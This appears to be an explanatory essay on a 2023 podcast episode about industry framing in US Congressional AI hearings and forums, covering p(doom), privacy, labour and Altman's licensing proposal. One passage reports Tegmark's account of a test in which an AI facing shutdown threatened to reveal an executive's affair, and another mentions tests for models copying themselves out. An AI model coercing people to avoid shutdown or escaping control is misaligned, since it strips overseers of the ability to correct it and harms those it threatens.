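# Bender, Hanna and Hendrix on Industry Framing in the 2023 Senate AI Hearings

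## The episode and the hearings it discusses

*Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* is a podcast in which the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticise inflated claims about artificial intelligence (AI). On 18 December 2023 they recorded its 22nd episode with Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet that covers technology and democracy. They discussed the hearings that the United States Congress had held on AI since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, Bender and Hanna (2023) argued that legislators had adopted the AI industry's way of talking about its products and were neglecting privacy, labour and companies' responsibilities. Hendrix mostly agreed. The complaint is about framing, which means presenting an issue so that one account of the problem, its cause and its remedy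 stands out.

Bender is a professor at the University of Washington who has studied the social effects of language technology since about 2017. Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and studies the data sets behind AI systems and the people who label them. Neither claims to be neutral, and on the website of their later book, *The AI Con*, they describe Hanna as an outspoken critic of the tech industry. Hendrix was a sympathetic guest. He had interviewed both hosts for his own podcast that July in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype* (Hendrix, 2023), and most of what is known about how their show works comes from that interview.

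The show began in a group chat where Bender, Hanna and some co-authors shared bad writing about AI. In August 2022 Bender came across a long blog post by a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, that she thought too tiring to rebut in text. She proposed mocking it in the style of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy in which a man and his robot companions make fun of bad old films as they watch them. According to DAIR's episode list, Bender and Hanna took three sittings to finish the post. They still use the same method. They show a text, which they call an artifact, on a live stream, read it aloud and stop wherever a phrase annoys them, while viewers comment in a chat.

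Reading like this is a good way to find out what a sentence takes for granted, but a poor way to judge how common such sentences are, because the hosts pick their texts for being bad. In July, Hanna answered a related complaint that the show ignores what the technology can do. She said that AI already has many admirers and that a critic doesn't need to become one first.

### Hearings and forums

The speakers use the word "hearings" loosely. It covers three kinds of event in the episode, and they leave very different records behind them.

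Two of the three are actual hearings. A House or Senate committee or subcommittee invites witnesses, who submit written statements, speak for a few minutes and then answer members' questions in public. Anyone can check what happened. The House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), for instance, is a verbatim record of a House hearing. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) is a rush transcript of the year's best-known Senate hearing, published the same day.

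The AI Insight Forums were closed-door meetings, separate from the committee hearings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced them in June 2023, saying that traditional committee hearings would not be adequate. He and three other senators (Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young) hosted nine forums between September and December, each on a set topic. Gabby Miller, a staff writer at Tech Policy Press, reports in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023) that more than 65 senators attended the first one and could not ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who was there, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent". No official transcript exists, so Miller reconstructed the discussions from public statements and from what participants told her afterwards. When Bender reads out a remark from a forum on the podcast, she is therefore reading a participant's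 recollection as Miller recorded it. The hosts nonetheless call the forums "hearings" in their show notes.

The dates that matter here all fall in 2023:

- 8 March: Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, opens a House Oversight subcommittee hearing with a statement by ChatGPT.
- 16 May: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies in public before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.
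- 13 September: Schumer holds the first Insight Forum. Altman attends.
- 18 October: Bender testifies before two subcommittees of the House Science Committee.
- 8 November: the Senate Homeland Security Committee holds a public hearing on the philosophy of AI.
- 29 November: Schumer, answering a reporter, welcomes Altman's return to OpenAI after its board had dismissed him.
- 6 December: Schumer holds the last two forums, one of them on "doomsday scenarios".

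### Nancy Mace's opening statement

The episode's first artifact is a recording of Mace's opening statement as chair of the subcommittee. Bender told listeners beforehand that they were about to hear ChatGPT's output, since she objects to playing people synthetic media without their knowledge. Mace had not warned her own audience. She read for several minutes about the promise of generative models, the ethical concerns around them and the need for government, industry and academia to work together, and then disclosed that ChatGPT had written every word up to that point. She believed it was the first opening statement of its kind at a hearing, although Representative Jake Auchincloss had read a similar text on the House floor some weeks before.

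Bender had found the recording in the autumn, while preparing for her own hearing, and remembered checking twice that a Republican was really saying these things. On a second listen she noticed how repetitive the text was and how awkwardly Mace read it. The official record confirms the repetition. Mace says AI must be "ethical, transparent, and beneficial" near the beginning and again near the end, with a close variant in between. Bender was more puzzled that anyone would use synthetic text as their own words where those words have consequences. Hanna asked whether any other technology had regulators who behaved like "walking advertisements" for it. Hendrix called the practice a party trick that lawmakers in many places had tried that year, and compared it to the first craze for selfies.

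The hosts faded out the part where Mace read a call for legislation that would make companies answer for what their AI systems do. They kept the part where she warned that AI could automate jobs, invade privacy and perpetuate inequality. Much of this matches what Bender and Hanna want from Congress, so the generated text is weak evidence that legislators talk like the industry. Hanna's point rests on the stunt and on Mace's own remark that the advances of recent weeks had been "radical" and "amazing".

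Two months later, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, did much the same, though none of the speakers mentions it. He opened the hearing of 16 May by playing a few sentences that ChatGPT had written, spoken by a software clone of his voice. He too was impressed, but he also used the recording as a warning, asking what would have happened if the program had produced an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender.

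Before going on, Bender said that not everything in Congress was hype. Some members and staff were asking good questions and keeping people in mind, she said, but the hosts were not focusing on them because "it's our job to go after the hype". She acknowledged that the resulting picture might be somewhat pessimistic, and she returned to the point at the end of the hour.

### The House background paper

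The second artifact came from the House Science Committee hearing on 18 October 2023, where Bender appeared with Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Michael Kratsios of the company Scale AI and Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress. *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023) is the hearing's nine-page charter, a briefing that committee staff write to prepare members. The hosts read out three paragraphs headed "Background" and found something wrong in nearly every sentence.

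They started with the definition of AI as computer systems that perform tasks which typically require human intelligence. Bender questioned the wording. She said that fraud detection is useful software, but that calling it a task for human intelligence doesn't help anyone understand it or build it better, and that the phrase is there to justify the name. Hanna disliked the list of fields that followed because it included language processing and robotics, which have longer histories of their own. She saw their inclusion as a kind of colonising. She also laughed at the description of "narrow AI" as AI that targets "singular things", and doubted that John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, as the definition's source stated, because she thought it was 1956. McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a workshop held at Dartmouth College the following summer, so both dates have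 a basis.

Bender next objected to the word "brainpower" as applied to the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, saying that they have none. If the word refers to anything, it refers to the engineers who write the software and the workers who label the data for it. This is her most characteristic objection, and it goes beyond style, because a metaphor that gives the product a brain leaves out the people who make it.

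She was even more critical of the claim that ChatGPT learns from text "to understand and generate human-like language". Bender (2023) told the subcommittees in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* that a language model has one task, which is to repeatedly produce a likely next word, given the words so far and the patterns in its training text. Readers supply the meaning, she argued, because people interpret language by imagining what a speaker meant, and until recently any coherent text had a speaker. She compared ChatGPT to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to yes-or-no questions. Players soon learn to ask only questions that the answers will fit, and chatbot users shape their prompts in a similar way. Researchers disagree about whether predicting words well enough might amount to some kind of understanding. Bender firmly holds that it does not, while the committee's staff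 had taken the opposite position, apparently without noticing that the question was disputed.

Bender thought the sentence about benefits to "nearly all aspects of our society" was cheerleading. She regarded "foundation models", a term that Stanford researchers popularised in 2021 for large general-purpose models, as an attempt to claim academic territory. The staff listed chatbots, translation and summarisation among the uses of language models. Bender accepted chatbots only as entertainment, for people who do not mind false or biased output or the labour conditions behind it. She said that smaller systems could probably translate and summarise just as well, but admitted that she would not expect a member of the House to know this.

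The hosts stopped at the bottom of the charter's second page. On the third, under "Risks", the staff wrote that AI systems can already do immediate harm, and described opaque decisions, false information, bias against particular groups and the concentration of talent and innovation in a handful of large companies. Several of these harms also appear in Bender's testimony. The staff gave long-term risks half a sentence, did not mention extinction, and put quotation marks around "learn". The three paragraphs the hosts covered therefore give a one-sided impression of the document.

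Later pages, however, would have supported the hosts' case better than anything they read aloud. The staff praised the American way of setting technical standards as "bottom-up, industry-led" and credited a market-driven approach with the best possible outcomes. Their footnote for ChatGPT cites OpenAI's own announcement, and their reading list includes an article from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In his statement for the hearing, the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, similarly urged caution about moving too quickly to strict regulation (Lucas, 2023).

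As an editor, Hendrix finds it hard to catch every phrase that credits software with human abilities. He concluded from the exercise that there is no substitute for checking each sentence, despite the volume of material and the billions of dollars of marketing behind it. Bender added, as she had in July, that many people earn a living by promoting AI and nobody is paid to answer them.

### From the forum tracker to the closing items

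The conversation then turned to the Senate when Bender read out part of the entry in Miller's tracker for the eighth forum, where Schumer had asked the guests for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that advanced AI leads to catastrophe. Hendrix contrasted this with the public hearing of 8 November. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Philosophy of AI* (2023) lists three academic witnesses: the economist Daron Acemoglu, the law professor Margaret Hu and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Adkins (2023), in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the experts urged Congress to regulate and not to repeat its past failures with new technology. Hendrix and Hanna both praised the session for dealing with present problems, especially labour.

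After a recording of Schumer's comments on Altman, Hendrix made the episode's only remark about Altman's appearance before the Senate. He said it had taken place "earlier this fall" and that several senators had dined with Altman the night before and called him Sam. The details are inaccurate. Altman gave no public testimony that autumn: Fortune (2025) describes his appearance in May 2025 as his first before Congress since May 2023. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* puts the dinner on 15 May 2023, with about 60 lawmakers, and KTVZ, which quoted Bender's criticism of it at the time, describes it as a dinner with House members. Hendrix had himself published the transcript of the May 2023 hearing, so he probably misspoke in live conversation, perhaps confusing the hearing with the September forum.

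Forty-seven minutes in, the hosts skipped a last artifact and turned to "Fresh AI Hell", their regular closing round of short items. One reported that British officials were using algorithms in decisions on welfare benefits and suspected sham marriages. Another was about a Brazilian asylum seeker who spent six months in American immigration detention, barely able to communicate because a translation tool could not process his dialect. Hendrix pointed out that President Biden's recent executive order on AI had given a leading role to the Department of Homeland Security, which runs that detention system. Bender had attended a briefing by the department on the order. She said officials there talked about protecting intellectual property and made clear that they meant the companies' models, not the work of the people whose writing and art had gone into them.

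The hosts ended with testimony they liked, which Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, gave to a Senate subcommittee on competition. West had warned that a few firms' dominance could spread one system's flaws through the economy, that companies with privileged data could charge higher prices, and that automated systems could shut some groups out of markets. She asked Congress to fund the agencies that already have authority, pass a federal privacy law with strict limits on data collection, and curb the power of the largest platforms. Hendrix said that a bipartisan privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, had come close to passing and had stalled with Schumer and other Senate Democrats while the chamber considered "exotic problems like p(doom)".

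Nobody in the episode mentions licensing, which would require developers to hold a revocable government permit to build or release certain AI models, although Altman had proposed it in May. Nobody uses the phrase "regulatory capture", which means that an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, though Miller uses it a few paragraphs below the passage that Bender read out. The speakers also don't examine the May hearing. The texts they critique are a House member's speech, a House staff paper, an account of a closed forum and a senator's reply to a reporter. They praise the public Senate hearing on philosophy and West's testimony at another. Their only criticism of a public Senate hearing is Hendrix's misdated remark about the dinner and the first names.

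## What the speakers mean by industry framing

The speakers never use the phrase "industry framing" in the episode or say what they mean by a frame. Entman's definition in *Framing* (1993) suits their argument. He wrote that to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was American foreign news during the cold war, in which reporters identified civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and endorsed American support for the other side.

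A frame need not have all four parts, and Entman thought that what it omits could matter as much as what it includes. He cited an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% of subjects chose a programme over a gamble when the researchers described it as saving 200 people, but only 22% did when they described it as letting 400 die. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because people bring their own ideas to what they read. Even if Schumer talks like a technology executive, that alone does not show that he picked up the language from one or that it affected any law.

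The speakers don't cite Entman, but their complaint and their alternative fit his four parts fairly well:

| Part of the frame | What the speakers hear from lawmakers | What they would say instead |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI may escape control, or America may lose its lead in it | Companies exploit data and workers, and sell automation that fails people |
| Cause | The technology, described as if it had a mind | The companies that build it and the agencies that use it |
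| Moral judgement | Innovation is good, and so is OpenAI's success | People's rights come before companies' freedom |
| Remedy | New laws for exotic dangers, so long as innovation continues | A privacy law, labour protections, testing and transparency duties |

The middle column contains two frames, one in which AI could end humanity and another in which it is so valuable that the country must not fall behind. These don't obviously belong together, and a company might gain from one and lose from the other, but the speakers move between them without noting the difference.

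Put as an argument, their case runs roughly like this:

1. Lawmakers speak of AI as if it were a mind.
2. They treat the chance of doom as a leading question.
3. They put innovation first and equate a company's success with the country's.
4. These habits crowd out privacy, labour and corporate accountability.

Bender's conclusion was that legislatures seem to "safeguard the interests of American corporations instead of the people in this country".

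### AI as a mind

The episode's evidence for this comes mostly from the House background paper, which uses the word "brainpower" and describes a chatbot as understanding. As a remedy, Bender suggested changing the grammar by replacing "threats from AI" with "threats from corporations doing massive data processing", which she admitted was wordier. She already did this in the opening lines of her House testimony, where she spoke of "the technologies being marketed as 'artificial intelligence'", a phrase that implies someone is marketing them.

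Companies promote the idea of a machine with a mind. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later promise that using its model would be like chatting with a friend of "PhD-level intelligence". It is less clear whether senators adopted the idea. Leach analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach identified three ideas that senators adopted from industry witnesses, none of them about machines having minds: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it advance American values.

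The general worry is reasonable. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating software as human, warns that public institutions may overstate how independent AI systems are and so obscure the human decisions behind them. It also notes that researchers don't yet know how much such language contributes to fears about future AI.

### Doom as the leading question

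Schumer opened the eighth AI Insight Forum, on 6 December 2023, by asking the 17 participants to give, in 30 seconds or less, their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Bender read Miller's account of this aloud in dismay. She called p(doom) a "completely made up number" and compared the discussion to one in a "sophomore dorm room". She said senators should focus on labour rights, privacy, and what a company must test and disclose before it automates something.

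Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the danger of advanced AI, had given a double-digit figure and was encouraged that the Senate was discussing the subject. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question. He said the outcome depends on what people decide, so it makes no sense to forecast it like the weather. Bender was not satisfied with his answer either, because Russell still took the danger seriously.

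She stopped reading just before a passage that complicates her case. Russell told Miller that a number of participants had put their p(doom) at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest because they work for AI companies or invest in them. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited them. If he is right, many of the people with money at stake were denying the risk of doom. Russell is not neutral, though. He had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and there is no transcript to check his account against. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* reported only that the answers varied widely and that some people declined to give one. Schumer, who wouldn't give his own number, told reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected.

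The podcast offers some support for Russell, since its hosts were closer to the investors than to him on whether to focus on doom. Hanna gave "rare props" to Andrew Ng for asking why people were focusing on doom when there were other harms to deal with. Ng manages an investment firm called AI Fund and was one of the 17. Hendrix complained about Andreessen Horowitz, which he said accuses anyone who slows AI down of murdering future humans. One of that firm's partners also attended, as did Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank broadly sympathetic to the industry. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar argued that dogmatic narratives should not drown out pragmatic discussion, and she likened the risk from AGI to the chance that physicists make a black hole in a particle accelerator.

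The industry was divided, though. Chief executives of AI companies had signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and both OpenAI and Anthropic sent people to the forum. Russell's remark is only about those who answered zero, so some company staff may have answered something else. Calling doom an industry framing would require showing which companies promoted it and what they got in return, which the speakers don't attempt in the episode.

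Doom was also not the Senate's main question in 2023. It was the opening topic at only one of nine forums, and the second hour of that forum was about solutions. Only two senators attended besides the four hosts. One participant said that even there, many speakers argued that addressing near-term harms such as discrimination and disinformation would help prevent long-term ones.

### Innovation and the national interest

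Hendrix recalled that Schumer called innovation the forums' "North Star" when he introduced them. Hendrix took this to mean that Congress would do nothing to impede innovation, and that a more just and equitable democracy was at best a secondary goal. Schumer named his policy plan the SAFE Innovation Framework, which is consistent with that reading, although the name also includes safety.

The speakers also discuss a recording from 29 November 2023, in which a reporter asked Schumer about the upheaval on OpenAI's board. Schumer said he had talked to "Sam", that most people thought Altman's return was good because "we want to stay in the lead on AI", and that there was "a sigh of relief in the industry and probably in the country". Bender objected that Schumer was treating Altman as a national treasure. Hendrix thought it odd to endorse an executive when, as far as he knew, nobody outside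 the board had learned why it had dismissed him. He pointed to Altman's large donations to Democrats as one explanation for Schumer's warmth. Schumer did also mention "other good companies big and small", and he was replying offhand in a corridor, not setting out a policy. Still, it is hard not to conclude, as the speakers did, that he took what was good for OpenAI to be good for the United States.

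The speakers had better evidence available and didn't use it. A few hours after the doomsday forum, Schumer hosted the ninth and last forum, on national security. Miller counted eight references to China or its government and investors in opening remarks of about 450 words. Schumer put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and most of the industry's representatives then asked for more government money to speed up development. Afterwards Schumer called for "robust investments to grow the defense AI industry", as Axios reported, and the head of the defence contractor Palantir suggested one percent of the Pentagon's budget. This framing has all of Entman's parts except perhaps an explicit moral judgement, and the companies that would receive the money were promoting it, so it meets the definition of an industry framing far more easily than p(doom) does.

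Leach found similar framing in the Judiciary hearings. NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", a metaphor that Senator Cory Booker had used in May. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's productive uses, although Altman had told him two months earlier that AI systems could not yet do such things. Blumenthal also said that a pause in development was not going to happen.

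Leach's study is limited as evidence. It relies on Bender and Hanna's own work for its account of AI, doesn't count how often each idea occurs, and counts ten of sixteen participants as industry in one place but lists 21 witnesses in another. And Blumenthal doubted a pause because he saw AI as a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. He had accepted that the technology was coming, but he was complaining about the companies.

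### Privacy, labour and accountability

The speakers' example of something crowded out is the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which Hendrix contrasted with the Senate's interest in p(doom). But he attributed the bill's delay to Senator Maria Cantwell's resistance and the California delegation's fear that a federal law would interfere with the state's own. The dates don't fit this example either. A House committee approved the bill in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the bill lapsed with that Congress in January 2023. At most, excitement about AI might have kept Congress from taking it up again.

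The speakers emphasize privacy law because they think it would deal with AI at the source. In the Senate testimony that Hanna read out, Sarah Myers West called such a law a "potent antidote" to a range of harms from algorithms, including harms to competition. She also wanted firm rules against uses of AI that had demonstrably hurt consumers. Hanna argued that a legislature can act on years of scholarship about data and privacy without first settling what AI is, despite companies' frequent claim that regulation can't keep up with them. West's proposals also keep attention on companies as the cause of harm, much as Bender's choice of words does.

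Congress did give time to these subjects. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, said the third forum, on 1 November, would address AI's impact on the workforce, and his original list of topics included copyright, privacy and liability. A week later, the Homeland Security Committee held its hearing on the philosophy of AI, which the speakers admired for its attention to present problems. Peters (2023), in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement*, warned there of risks to democracy, civil liberties and "even our human agency". A single hearing could cover both present problems and existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Center for AI Policy (2023), in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, praised senators for discussing existential risk and mentioned that they had also covered privacy, misinformation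 and jobs.

State legislatures don't seem fixated on doom either. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks in state committees' reports on AI with those in research on how people use computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers, and overreliance on AI in 27% and 32%. The state committees significantly underemphasised severe but unlikely scenarios.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) criticized the distraction argument step by step. They reconstructed it as the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate, and lets companies steer attention, including that of politicians, to the future, so that present harms go unaddressed. They found little evidence for most of these links. They argued, for example, that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation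 for the investment, and that tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their products by playing down the risks. They also noted that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but they concede that there may be some trade-offs. A regulator worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

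This shows only that lawmakers talked about present harms. Bender and Hanna were asking for more than that, since a forum on the workforce doesn't itself protect workers. But on the day of the doomsday forum, Axios reported that plans for guardrails of any kind were still vague, and that dozens of other priorities and party disputes over spending were in the way. Ordinary congressional paralysis would explain the lack of laws even if nobody had raised p(doom).

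### Do stories about doom distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, citing an article by Hanna and Bender as a source for the claim. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. Half of the second group was British and everyone else was American. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts, either all about existential threats, all about immediate harms or all about benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years and how serious it would be.

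Reading about doom made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. If doom distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, with P values in brackets. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values for the number of tests, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

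| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

One of the seven estimates is negative. It narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

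*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. Unlike a survey respondent, who can give every risk a high rating, a committee chair with one free morning has to choose a topic. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in accepting the result as a refutation of the distraction claim. It objects only that Hoes announced the result with the words "sci-fi doom". According to the University of Zurich, Hoes herself claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

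### Sanders and the argument in 2026

In late April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. His guests included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger. On 4 May, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the panel in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher. All three were dismayed, partly because Sanders has spent his career defending labour against large companies.

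In the first clip, Sanders said that the richest and most powerful people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". In the next, he regretted that governments had neither paused development nor signed a treaty. Schumer asked about the same problem in 2023, but Sanders blames the companies for it and wants a remedy that would stop them from doing what they most want to do. Under Entman's scheme, this is a different frame, and one that is very hard to see as the industry's.

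Maréchal replied that the panel placed agency in an imaginary future being and so excused the people who build, sell and profit from AI. Bender conceded that Krueger sounded as though he was holding the companies accountable, and guessed that this was how such people had won Sanders over. Maréchal also said that effective altruists, whose movement funds much of the work on existential risk, were spending heavily on congressional primaries. That would make them a lobby worth watching, but Maréchal described them as feuding with the technology industry's right wing, so accusing them of buying political influence is different from accusing them of serving the industry.

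Hanna repeated the crowding-out claim with a new example. She said that doom was taking "all the other oxygen out of the room", and that SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, had foreclosed policy on discrimination, labour and copyright. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Swoboda and colleagues note that he feared it would burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation. In this case, the innovation frame prevailed over the doom frame. They also note that he signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content, which shows that SB 1047 did not block all other AI legislation. Sanders complained that the Senate had held no serious discussions of the existential threat, and the hosts went back to Schumer's 2023 forum for a counterexample.

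Much of the episode rests on the view that the danger is made up. Bender said that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is "never gonna happen". She described AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as "synthetic text extruding machines" connected to other software so that they take "random actions". When Krueger said that the leading companies use AI to write almost all their code, Hanna called the claim "bullshit" and asked for evidence. She was also unimpressed that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, had risen from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%, because such tests are poor evidence of real-world performance and the answers may have been in the training data.

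Tegmark told the panel about an experiment in which an AI learned that it would be shut down at five o'clock. It found in the company's emails that the chief executive responsible for the shutdown was having an affair, and wrote to him threatening to reveal it. Bender answered that Anthropic had been writing interactive fiction with its model Claude, and that the output was a string of words roughly matching the story. That is a fair reason not to treat a staged test as a real incident, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about agents, which by her own description can act through other software. A threatening email does damage even if the program that sent it doesn't understand it. And if Tegmark described the test correctly, "random" is the wrong word for a threat addressed to the one person who could call off the shutdown.

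This makes it difficult to sort AI's dangers into real ones that companies cause and imaginary ones in which software acts on its own, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is coming or that it would kill anyone. Companies build the agents and decide which systems to connect them to, so Bender's rule about keeping the corporation in the sentence applies here too. People can follow that rule without sharing her view of what the software can do. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a similar case on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They ask for attention to accountability instead of AGI, but say they take long-term risks seriously too.

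## Altman's testimony and the licensing proposal

If senators had adopted the AI industry's way of talking, it should show in the hearing of 16 May 2023. Altman testified that day before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising current AI systems. Near the end, Hendrix's rush transcript wrongly attributes several of Altman's answers to Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican.

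### Extinction and everything else

The senators said very little about extinction. Blumenthal, who chaired, quoted Altman's remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have meant the loss of jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. This is an odd reading of "existence", and it turned a warning about extinction into a question about unemployment.

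Altman went along with the focus on jobs, predicting that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would automate some away and create better ones. He told the senators to think of it as "a tool, not a creature". That is close to what Bender wants lawmakers to hear, and it came from the executive whose influence worried her. Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was probably not employment and that Altman had never said what it was. Altman then said that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world" in many possible ways, but he did not elaborate. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was no more explicit. It covered privacy, children, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs, and its closest reference to catastrophe was a phrase about capabilities that might destabilise public safety and national security.

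Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana was blunter, asking the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to "kill all of us" and to name two or three rules they would make. Montgomery talked about transparency and Marcus about safety reviews. Only Altman directly addressed Kennedy's hypothesis, which he used to argue for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

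Hawley opened by wondering whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, but the harms he later listed were lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections. He asked whether he had missed anything but didn't wait for an answer. The other senators mostly had concrete worries too. Marsha Blackburn wanted to know who would pay songwriters, Amy Klobuchar had got ChatGPT to invent a polling place, and Alex Padilla asked about languages other than English. Jon Ossoff asked about children, about police seeking warrants based on a prediction, and about a national privacy law, which Altman said would be good.

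Near the end of the hearing, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and called that appropriate, but he also wanted time for the dangers of more capable systems. Blumenthal replied that those dangers might be closer than many people appreciate. He was receptive to this concern but had not organised the hearing around it.

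This counts against the claim that talk of doom crowded out privacy and accountability, at least at this hearing. It answers the complaint about labour less well, because the senators asked how many jobs would disappear but hardly discussed the rights of the people doing them, which was Bender's concern.

### How licensing would work

Altman was clearer about his remedy than about his fears. In his opening statement he suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. His written version was softer, with "licensing or registration requirements". The difference is important, because a register tells the government that a model exists, while a licence gives it the chance to refuse. When Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman dropped the weaker option. Put together from his various answers, the scheme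 would run like this:

1. Congress creates a new agency and draws a line between the most powerful models and the rest.
2. A developer whose work falls above the line must get a licence from the agency.
3. The agency sets safety standards, and each model has to pass specific tests before release. One of Altman's examples was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild".
4. Independent experts, who work for neither the company nor the agency, check whether the model meets the standards.
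5. The agency can take the licence away from a developer that doesn't comply.

Altman preferred this to the six-month pause proposed in the open letter that Marcus and Russell had signed. He told Hawley that what mattered was whether a model passed audits and safety standards, and he saw no reason yet to stop training new ones. Blumenthal and Cory Booker agreed with Altman and dismissed a pause, arguing that rivals would carry on regardless. Marcus also thought a pause was unrealistic and said he had only wanted to draw attention to the problem.

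The licensing scheme depends on which models Congress decides to cover, and Ossoff asked Altman to suggest a cutoff. The easier of the two methods Altman offered was a compute threshold, which would cover any model that takes more than a set amount of computing power to train. Developers can estimate that amount before they start training, so an agency could act early. But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger, and Altman said the threshold would have to change as researchers found more efficient algorithms.

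Altman preferred a capability threshold, which would cover any model that could, for example, change a person's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion or manipulation, or help create new biological agents. This tracks the actual danger more closely but is harder to apply. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a capability threshold suits a licence to release a model much better than a licence to develop one, and Altman had asked for both. The persuasion example is also awkward for OpenAI, because a strict agency might have decided that GPT-4 already met that threshold. Earlier that morning, Altman had told Hawley that the ability of such models to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year.

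When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what sort of licensing he had in mind, Altman said he wanted it for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time, and not for what current models could do. Two years later, in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term". A sceptic could fairly say that OpenAI was volunteering for strict rules that would begin at some unknown date and would not cover its existing products. Altman's own explanation was that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects needed room to work.

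### Who wanted it

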